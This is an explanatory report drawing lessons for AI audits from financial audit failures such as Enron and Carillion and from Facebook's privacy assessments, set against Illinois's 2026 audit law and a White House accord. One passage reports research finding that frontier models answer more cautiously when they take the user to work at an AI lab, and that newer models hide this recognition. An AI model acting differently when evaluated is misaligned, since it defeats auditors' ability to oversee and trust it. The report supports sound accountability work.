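# Lessons for AI audits from financial audit failures and other assurance industries

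## What an audit is, who pays for it, and how AI audits are arranged

An audit checks an organisation's claims, systems or conduct against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. Audits, certification, ratings and other assessments are all forms of assurance, the business of giving outsiders justified confidence in a claim. Company accounts are the best-known subject of audits, but auditors and raters also examine privacy programmes, factories and companies' environmental records. In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits of the largest frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The same year, six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Writers on AI governance disagree about what the older assurance industries' long record of failures and repairs implies for these plans.

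### Kinds of audit, and what an auditor promises

In a first-party audit, a company checks itself, usually through an internal team that answers to senior managers or the board. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier, as when a supermarket sends its own inspectors to a cannery. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither the audited firm nor its customer, but the audited firm may still choose the auditor, negotiate the fee and pay it. This arrangement, called the auditee-pays model, is normal for audits of company accounts.

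Suppose a furniture maker wants a bank loan. Its accounts show a profit of £2 million and unsold stock worth £5 million, but the bank cannot count the stock itself. An accounting firm's staff audit the accounts by counting the stock in two of the company's six warehouses, asking a sample of customers to confirm what they owe, and tracing some recorded sales to bank receipts. They set a threshold, say £100,000, below which an error would be too small to affect a reader's decision. If they find no larger error, the firm signs an opinion that the accounts are free of material misstatement.

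Such an opinion gives what accountants call reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. The auditor tests samples and relies partly on documents and explanations from managers, so even a competent auditor may miss a fraud in which, for example, a finance director and a warehouse manager fake the stock records together. A clean opinion also does not mean that the business is doing well. Accounts that accurately record a terrible year can receive one, although the auditor should also flag serious doubt about whether the company will survive.

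The bank's loan officer may take the same opinion to mean that nobody is stealing and that the company will repay its loan. The difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertakes to find is called the expectation gap. It complicates any argument based on audit failures, because a company's collapse after a clean report is evidence of a bad audit only if a proper audit would have found the problem.

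### Why the payer matters

In the example, the furniture maker pays for the audit and the bank reads the report. In most markets, buyers who get bad work go elsewhere, as a diner does after a bad meal. The buyer of an audit, however, may prefer bad work, because a lax auditor finishes sooner and raises fewer objections. The furniture maker can also decline to reappoint a strict auditor. The bank has no contract with the auditor and cannot see how many sofas the auditor counted. It may learn that the audit was poor only when the furniture maker fails, perhaps years later.

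Company law softens this in places. In many countries shareholders formally appoint the auditor, and a committee of outside directors often manages the relationship, but the company still pays the auditor.

It is hard to get the people who rely on an audit to pay for it. A company's lenders, shareholders and suppliers all benefit from the audit whoever funds it, so each would rather someone else paid. The company already holds the records and can borrow more cheaply when lenders trust its accounts. There are therefore practical reasons for the company to pay, and a fee from the client does not prove that an auditor changed a conclusion in the client's favor.

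The fee puts pressure on auditors, and regulators of company audit have several safeguards against it. The main one is auditor independence, meaning freedom from financial, personal or contractual ties that could bias the auditor's conclusion. Much of the argument about independence concerns non-audit services, which are the consulting, tax or other work that an audit firm sells to a client it also audits. A firm with a large consulting contract has more to lose from a dispute over the accounts. Audit oversight bodies, such as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), set rules for auditors, inspect their work and punish failures.

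An AI audit has a wider range of readers, including business customers, insurers, regulators, and people a failure could harm even though they never used the product. Hardly any of them could hire an auditor or get the developer to give one access.

### The Illinois law

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Much of the Act follows earlier laws in California and New York. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state. The Act also adds annual independent compliance audits of these companies, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies this as the first such requirement in US law. Cooley's *Illinois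 SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the Act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Each year the developer must retain an independent third party to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls for compliance. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier safety. The state disclosure and whistleblower duties start sooner, on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

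In Illinois, the developer retains the auditor, so it chooses the auditor and would ordinarily pay the fee. Illinois has in effect adopted the model used for company accounts, in which the audited company pays. Much therefore depends on what "independent" means. In company audit, the word covers detailed rules about shareholdings, loans, consulting work and staff who move between auditor and client. A firm that helped a developer write its safety framework and audited it the next year would test how Illinois applies the word.

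AI auditing also lacks a settled standard of work. In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to a set of written rules. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Bramwell (2026), in a column for accountants titled *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, writes that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist." That may prove too pessimistic, since the law leaves more than a year for one to form, and a legal duty to buy audits gives firms a good reason to start selling them. The same demand could also attract unqualified firms.

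Illinois's SB 315 has each developer create and implement its own framework, covering matters such as catastrophic-risk assessment, cybersecurity and risks from internal use of its models, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An audit of compliance will therefore largely measure a company against promises it wrote itself. A developer with modest promises could pass easily. Taking that result as a finding that its models are safe would be an example of the expectation gap.

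Congress may change the arrangement. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft under which developers would obtain audits from designated "Independent Verification Organizations", according to a summary by the policy consultancy ML Strategies. Designation would narrow a developer's choice of auditor. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed the draft in that form, the block might apply to the Illinois audits.

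### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general.) The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, the AI developer that now belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page text:

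- The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
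- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Only the third layer is a third-party audit. In the others, the company checks itself, using checkers who vary in how separate they are from the work.

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) identifies "police yourselves" as one of the day's terms. The signatories did leave room for later legislation, and *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start.

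The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. The commitments remain voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also odd, because an audit needs criteria and the companies could hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards those auditors would use to judge them.

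Desai's (2026) more basic objection, in *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord calls for independent assessment without defining who qualifies to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. Customers could mistake that report for an endorsement of the whole system. Critics use the term "audit-washing" for deliberately using a weak or ill-defined audit to gain credit for conduct that has not changed.

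Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may audit, since it already holds accreditations. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, calls for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones, and his firm would probably benefit too. Their interest is a reason to be wary of the remedy more than of the complaint. Mascellino's layer-by-layer account of the accord supports the complaint. It lists a requirement that the auditor be independent, but no test of independence, no qualifications and no rule on fees.

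### Who evaluates AI developers now

Potential AI auditors include nonprofit research organisations such as Transluce, which depend heavily on philanthropic money, and commercial assessors such as Schellman, which are funded by client fees. Some academics also audit on the side, including Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies.

Qualified AI auditors are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. If that is roughly right, a thorough audit of a frontier developer needs far more than a few specialists in testing models.

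Access is the larger constraint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a January proposal for a private audit market, describes it most fully. Several contributors work at evaluation organisations, so they know the contracts at first hand and have a stake in better ones. The paper reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives more access, it usually does so through a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of the results.

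The auditor of a British company has a statutory right to see the company's books. An AI evaluator gets only the access its contract grants, and the developer can decline to sign another contract. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from a developer has to stay on good enough terms with it to be given access again.

Government testers are publicly funded, but they still test models by agreement with developers. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). Developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards, which lets testers see more of what a model can do. The tests cover capabilities and security, which is narrower than checking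 whether a company keeps its safety promises.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The specialists Krywko interviewed were unimpressed. Chiodo thinks auditors who work and socialise with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expects political and commercial interests to influence redactions. Neither offered evidence from an actual placement. Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents,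 which is difficult to arrange from a distance.

AI auditors face a problem that the furniture maker's auditor does not, because a model may behave differently when it is being audited. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they take the user to be. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, according to Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, so an auditor is less likely to notice that a model has recognised them.

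### The two positions

Some people argue that auditors who depend on the companies they audit drift into compliance theatre, meaning procedures that produce evidence of compliance without reducing the harm they are meant to control. They cite Enron and Carillion, which collapsed after their auditors had approved the accounts, and expect AI audits to fail in the same way.

People on the other side argue that those failures show which parts of an audit market need designing: who may audit, what ties the auditor may have, what the auditor gets to see, and who inspects the auditor's work. They want to build such a market for AI because they don't trust developers to check themselves or governments to do all the checking.

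## The case against auditors who depend on their clients, from Enron to Carillion

Enron, a Houston energy trading company, reported rising profits through the late 1990s and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited Enron since 1985 and approved its accounts every year. People who distrust auditors paid by their clients often start with this case, which is strong partly because Andersen's partners put their worries in writing.

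### What Arthur Andersen approved

Enron carried out much of its deception through partnerships it created to hold assets and debts. The accounting rules of the time let Enron leave a partnership out of its accounts if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the capital and Enron did not control it. Enron could then keep debts there and book profits on deals with the partnership as if it were an independent company. In one partnership, Chewco, some of the outsiders' 3% was borrowed money that Enron's side had secured with cash. Enron's finance chief ran other partnerships and made millions of dollars from them. In November 2001 Enron admitted errors in its accounts going back to 1997 and cut its reported profits by nearly $600 million.

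Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had hidden the Chewco arrangement. If so, even a tougher auditor might have missed it. Andersen's approval of the 1997 accounts is harder to excuse. Its staff proposed $51 million of corrections, nearly half of Enron's $105 million profit that year. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen signed anyway on the ground that the sum was too small to matter to a reader.

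In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Critics argue that fees like these compromise an audit, partly because the auditor ends up checking work it helped to design. Andersen's staff advised on the accounting for Enron's partnerships, and according to an inquiry by Enron's board, the firm billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and one related group of partnerships. An auditor who objected to the partnerships would have been admitting that Andersen had sold Enron bad advice.

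The other is fear of losing the client. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether Enron was too risky to keep. An email about the meeting mentioned that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and the partners decided to keep Enron. The next month Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass, an in-house accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to several of Enron's methods.

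Besides Enron, Andersen's failures included Sunbeam and Waste Management, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group that puts investors' losses from these and other Andersen cases at more than $300 billion. The group also accuses Andersen of conspiring with its clients, which goes further than the courts did. KPMG, which was also paid by the clients it audited, had a scandal at Xerox in those years, which suggests that Andersen was not simply an unusually bad firm.

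### Where the dependence lay

Enron's $52 million was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion. Nobody running the firm as a whole would have knowingly risked it for that share of revenue, but the firm collapsed because of Enron. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as regulators closed in, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when almost nothing of the firm was left.

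The dependence more likely lay with the individual partner and his office. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, had built his position on that account, and losing it would have been a disaster for him and a heavy blow to the Houston office. Ramanna (2020) similarly argues in *The real problem with accounting firms* that the firms don't reward auditors who challenge clients. In July 2020 Britain's audit regulator changed its rules on audit partners' pay so that consulting fees would influence their judgement less, but Ramanna thought the change fell short.

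An independence rule for AI auditors could cap the share of revenue a firm takes from any one client. Andersen would have easily met such a cap, but a specialist AI auditor might not. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and a small firm that audits two of them could depend on each for a large part of its income.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses Enron as its example of failed outside scrutiny and gives four causes: the auditors lacked independence from management, they had reasons not to criticise, auditing standards were formulaic, and the committee overseeing the auditors lacked expertise and resources. Only the first two concern dependence. Formulaic standards and a weak committee would have remained even if a public fund had paid Andersen. The paper's proposed framework, ASPIRE, is correspondingly broad, covering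 access, a searching attitude, proportionality to risk, independence, resources and expertise. For independence, developers would give up some control over who examines them, how the examiners are paid, what they may ask and what happens to the results.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) draw on audits in many fields, including finance, health care and the environment. They see a clear precedent for auditors being compromised because the audited company chose, paid or employed them. They worry that governments will require AI audits without settling who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see and who can read the result.

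Jim Germer, who writes for accountants, instead criticizes AI developers for vouching for themselves. His May 2026 column in Accounting Today, *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, argues mainly from the 1929 crash, when investors had relied on companies to do the same. Germer thinks AI developers are now in that position because the same company decides what "reliable" means, trains the system, tests it and reports the result. He asks for an auditor who is independent, has unrestricted access to the records and applies a standard that someone else wrote. He mentions Enron in one line, as the kind of disaster the AI industry should not wait for, but it is an awkward example because Enron's auditor met all three conditions on paper. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, August 2026) puts more weight on "truly independent verification" and on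 records made at the time of the events. Germer finds both missing from the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, dealt fairly directly with auditors who check their own work. An audit firm may no longer keep an audit client's books, design its financial systems, run its internal audit or sell it several other services. Tax advice and some other work remain legal if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. That committee now hires the auditor, sets the fee and supervises the audit. The lead partner must step down from the audit after five years. The Act also created the PCAOB to oversee a profession that had largely policed itself. The PCAOB's *The Moral Backbone of the Capital Markets* says the scandals had by then led investors to doubt the audit itself.

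Audited companies still pay their auditors. A committee of outside directors is better placed to hire an auditor than a finance chief with something to hide, but one firm can keep the same client for decades. Auditors therefore still fear losing clients, though less than before the reform.

Brundage and colleagues borrow heavily from reforms like these. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, staff to wait before moving between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop a developer from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want a PCAOB-style body to oversee AI auditors. But they call for urgent work on alternatives to having clients pay their auditors, an arrangement Congress left in place in 2002.

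A forum post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, describes the audits in a draft federal bill as "SOX for AI", after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That Act requires managers to set up internal controls over the accounts and, at larger companies, requires the auditor to test them. Under the draft bill, a developer would likewise write its own safety framework. An outside body would check twice a year whether the developer follows the framework, and would also judge whether it is good enough.

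### Carillion and the British reforms

Carillion, a British construction company that also ran services for schools, hospitals and prisons, collapsed in January 2018. In a Board Agenda article, Arleen McGichen, who heads the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, counts more than 3,000 lost jobs, 30,000 affected subcontractors and £148 million of lost public money. KPMG audited Carillion for all 19 years of the company's existence and earned £29 million from the work. It approved the 2016 accounts in March 2017, and that July Carillion cut £845 million from the value of its contracts.

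Two parliamentary committees that investigated Carillion called the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) a "cosy club". Their criticism extended beyond KPMG. Deloitte had run Carillion's internal audit, EY had advised on its rescue, and PwC had advised the company before managing its liquidation. A company that wanted a large auditor that had neither worked for Carillion nor hoped to would have struggled to find one.

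KPMG's fees from Carillion averaged about £1.5 million a year, a trivial amount for the firm. Consulting explains much less here than at Enron, while long familiarity and poor work explain more. In a 2023 report, the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), criticised KPMG for failing to follow "the most basic and fundamental audit concepts" and, according to Raconteur, also recorded auditors joking about the quality of their own work. The FRC set a fine of £30 million, then reduced it because the firm cooperated. In a separate case, a tribunal found that KPMG staff had given the FRC's inspectors false documents about the Carillion audit, which shows that those who inspect auditors can be misled too.

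Few writers on AI auditing cite Carillion. Much of the literature is American, and Raji and colleagues, for example, deliberately limit themselves mainly to the United States. The omission matters because the Carillion case suggests that a ban on consulting would not be enough. An AI auditor who sold only audits could still become lenient after years with the same developer.

The government commissioned reviews of the regulator, the audit market and the purpose of audit. Sir John Kingman's 2018 review compared the FRC to "a rather ramshackle house" and made 83 recommendations, according to Gill's *The government is wrong to ditch plans*. The main one was to create a new regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, with powers set out in law. A Conservative government accepted the idea in 2019. A Labour government promised the legislation in 2024, but by then it was only a fraction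 of the original proposals, according to AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform*.

On 19 January 2026 the government dropped its audit reform legislation. In *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*, McDougall (2026) gave MPs three reasons: some of the measures would raise costs for business, reform had become less pressing because audits and their regulation had improved, and parliamentary time was short. The minister still hopes to put the FRC on a proper legal footing at some point. Gill accepts that the FRC has improved but says better management cannot make up for the powers it lacks. The FRC relies on voluntary payments from the industry it regulates for nearly 40% of its income, and it can punish directors only if they are accountants. Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026) reported that shareholder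 and business groups had told the government more companies would collapse without adequate warning.

The audit firms made one large change without a new law. By 2024 the Big Four had separated their audit practices from consulting, with independent audit boards, according to *Eight years after Carillion* (2026) from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body in England and Wales. The separation is operational, so each firm still owns both businesses. Clients also still pay their auditors. ICAEW argues that audit quality has steadily improved since Carillion, and reports that 90% of big firms' audits in its latest monitoring round were good or generally acceptable. ICAEW was grading its own members, but the FRC's chief executive describes the same trend. ICAEW has not used the improvement to argue against legislation. In *Government abandons audit reform bill*, its chief executive called the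 decision to drop the bill a disappointment.

Brackley and Leaver, of the University of Sheffield, are much more critical. Their group, the Audit Reform Lab, examined the 250 largest publicly traded companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022. In three out of four cases, the auditor's last report before the collapse contained no warning that the company might not survive, though auditors can give that warning without being certain of a collapse. Among the Big Four, EY warned in 20% of its cases, PwC in 23%, Deloitte in 36% and KPMG in 38%. Firms outside the Big Four warned in 17%. The researchers add that regulatory fines from 2015 to 2022 averaged 0.85% of the Big Four's profits, too little to change anyone's behaviour.

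ICAEW objected that the research neglected directors' part in these collapses and the government's failure to legislate. Firms outside the Big Four also complicate the critics' argument, because they generally sell less consulting and don't belong to the cosy club, yet they warned least often. They may depend more on each client, which would support the critics, or they may just have less expertise. A warning can also cause a collapse by frightening lenders, so an auditor has a reason to hesitate even when nobody is pressuring it. And all these companies paid their own auditors, so they can't be compared with companies that didn't. The figures are good evidence that auditors often fail to warn of a collapse, but much weaker evidence about why.

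### Whether audits got better

The PCAOB's inspections are the longest test of the American reforms. Its inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and publish Part I.A deficiencies, which are cases where the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* stresses that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, and that results may not be comparable from year to year.

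The newest results look excellent. Across all the firms inspected, the deficiency rate fell from 38% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, according to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. For the Big Four it fell from 20% to 8%. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest US firms:

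| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, has doubts about this in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He puts the odds that chance produced the Big Four's one-year fall at 1 in 14,000, and estimates that the earlier trend would have brought the rate down to between 14% and 17%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. The 2025 reports were also approved on dates spread over nine weeks, while the previous year's were all approved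 on the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the Commission to remove findings, but admits that he is speculating about a secret process.

Some of the evidence points the other way. The acting chair reported better preliminary results in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, before the new chairman took office in February 2026. Smaller American firms also improved a great deal, which would be hard to explain if regulators were only favouring the Big Four. But a generally softer regulator could explain both, and enforcement did slow sharply. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed cases over audit work in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. By contrast, an international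 survey of audit regulators found problems in a slightly larger share of listed-company audits in 2025, continuing a rise since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

The longer record is hard to use in the argument over fees. Thomson Reuters gives the Big Four's rate as 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. The rate more than doubled and then fell by two-thirds while companies kept paying their auditors, so something else must have changed it, whether staffing, technology or the strictness of the inspectors. The rates still can't show that client fees are harmless, because the PCAOB has no comparable set of audits that somebody else paid for.

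Defenders of the reforms also cite the fall in restatements, the corrections companies issue when they find serious errors in their published accounts. Restatements peaked in the US in 2006 and then fell for most of the next decade and a half, apart from a jump in 2021 when many shell companies had to correct the same accounting mistake. Companies restate only the errors that somebody finds, so a fall can mean cleaner accounts or less searching. Still, the fall lasted for years while inspectors were checking auditors' work and managers were testing their own controls. It is probably the best evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley did some good, though it doesn't show which part of the Act helped.

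KPMG's bank audits are the critics' best recent example. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic clean audit reports shortly before all three failed in the spring of 2023. In 2025 Democrats on a Senate subcommittee published a report criticizing those audits. Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025) describes an allegation that top partners campaigned to keep a bank as a client, and that the bank failed weeks after a clean audit.

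KPMG has defended its work, and it has a partial defense for Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had lost about $15 billion on long-term bonds as interest rates rose. It disclosed the loss in the notes to its accounts, and accounting rules let it leave the loss out of its profits. Depositors then tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. Some of the criticism therefore reflects the expectation gap, although KPMG still had to flag any serious doubts about the bank's survival. The alleged campaign to keep a client is closer to what happened at Andersen in February 2001, and it came two decades after Congress restricted auditors' consulting but still let companies pay their own auditors. But firms in every trade fight to keep their clients, and the allegation does not establish that KPMG's auditors changed a conclusion to keep this one.

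## Audits without firm standards: Facebook's privacy assessments, ESG ratings and hiring software

Andersen and KPMG checked company accounts against accounting rules that their clients had not written. Newer fields often have no such rules, and the company being audited may help write the test. Critics of AI auditing treat this as a separate problem from the auditor's fee, since even an honest auditor will pass a bad company if the test is easy enough. One of their main examples is Facebook, now called Meta, which has had to obtain outside assessments of its privacy practices since 2012.

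### Facebook's first assessor

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC had accused it of telling users they could limit who saw their information while still sharing it with outside app developers. The settlement became a binding order in 2012, requiring Facebook to run a privacy programme and get an outside assessment of it every two years for 20 years. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the assessor had to follow "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession" and certify that the privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance, but did not have to list weaknesses.

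Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy practices, and PwC gave it the same favourable verdict three times, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The third report covered February 2015 to February 2017. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the third report, put the number of users at 87 million and pointed out that PwC had written the report after the data was taken.

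The quiz collected most of the data in 2014, so PwC's failure to catch the problem is more obvious in its second report, which covered that year. But Facebook had known about the problem since at least December 2015, when the Guardian reported it, and PwC still found the controls effective for the next period.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains how a company could pass in these circumstances. The assessments of Facebook and Google were "attestations", in which managers state what controls the company has and the assessor looks for evidence that the statement is true. The managers also choose the criteria. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. According to another expert, an assessor might check that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords,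 while an auditor would try to set up an account with a weak one.

Google's assessor checked seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. A company could satisfy all seven and still misuse people's data. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, cites Berkeley law professor Chris Hoofnagle's finding that Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance during a period when the company lost several court rulings over its services. Hoofnagle complained in 2016 that policymakers wrongly think these assessments are as rigorous as formal audits, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*.

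IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* distinguishes an auditor, who applies criteria set in advance, from an assessor, who certifies that a company meets a standard the company set for itself. Accountants use the words more loosely, and Gray notes that they count an attestation as a type of audit. So renaming the report would not have helped much. Gray worked from redacted copies, and the blacked-out pages may describe tougher tests.

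Requiring assessors to follow "generally accepted" standards did little to restrain Facebook. The American accountants' professional body had published detailed privacy criteria but only recommended them, so an assessor could comply without using them. Illinois's AI audit law uses a very similar phrase and also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. Goodman and Trehu see a related weakness in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms. The auditors mainly check that a platform assessed its own risks and that its remedies fit the risks it found.

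The FTC was partly to blame. The 2012 order required Facebook to send the agency the first report, but later ones only if asked. According to MLex, that first report, from 2013, already contained a caveat about the phone and device makers that had access to users' data. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

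### A harsher report under new rules

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) then changed the rules for assessments:

| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chooses; an FTC official must approve | The same, but a committee of outside directors must also approve |
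| Removal of assessor | No specific rule | Needs a majority of that committee |
| Conclusion | Certify that the controls work | Judge how well each part works and identify any gaps or weaknesses |
| Managers' word | No limit on relying on it | No finding may rest mainly on it |
| Evidence | Explain why the controls are suitable | List the documents, tests and interviews, and explain why they are enough |
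| Delivery to the FTC | First report only, then on request | Every report |

Facebook still chose and hired its own assessor, this time the consulting firm Protiviti. Swift (2021) obtained a redacted summary of Protiviti's first report, which ran to 230 pages, and described it in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*. Protiviti had used principles from NIST and said it had not relied on managers' assertions. It found the foundations of a good programme in place but concluded that "substantial additional work is required". Facebook did meet some requirements. For example, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, Protiviti found a working process for getting users' consent to facial recognition.

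In May 2023 the FTC used Protiviti's findings to argue for much stricter limits on Meta. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, the number of gaps and the severity of the worst deficiencies together posed substantial risks to the public. Some of the problems were in Meta's oversight of outside companies that receive users' data, the area at the centre of the Cambridge Analytica affair. Meta had thus received a much harsher report than before, even though it still chose its own assessor. This is good evidence that audit rules matter, and it counts against the view that an assessor hired by the company will always be lenient.

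This is still only one case, and other things had changed besides the rules. Protiviti was a different firm, and it was examining a six-month-old programme against a longer list of requirements. Everyone involved also knew that the FTC had just punished Facebook heavily. Facebook's own account, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021), describes the recommendations as what one would expect for a complex programme at such an early stage. That is a fair point, but Facebook had already been under order for eight years, which limits how much allowance it deserves for the programme being new.

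The FTC also accused Meta of misleading users about two products. Coding errors had let children on Messenger Kids talk to people their parents had not approved, and had let some apps keep receiving data from people who had stopped using those apps. Protiviti can't be credited or blamed for either problem, because both ended before the period it examined. Meta (2024) says it disclosed the errors itself.

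In its reply to the FTC, Meta also argues more generally that a programme can have gaps and still be effective, and that misusing a candid assessment will hurt the FTC's own efforts later. Meta benefits from this argument, but the worry is reasonable. If a company knows that each weakness an assessor reports may bring new restrictions, it has more reason to look for an assessor who reports few. Under the FTC's proposal, Meta could not release any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. An assessor chosen by Meta could then hold up every launch, and would probably come under far more pressure than PwC ever did.

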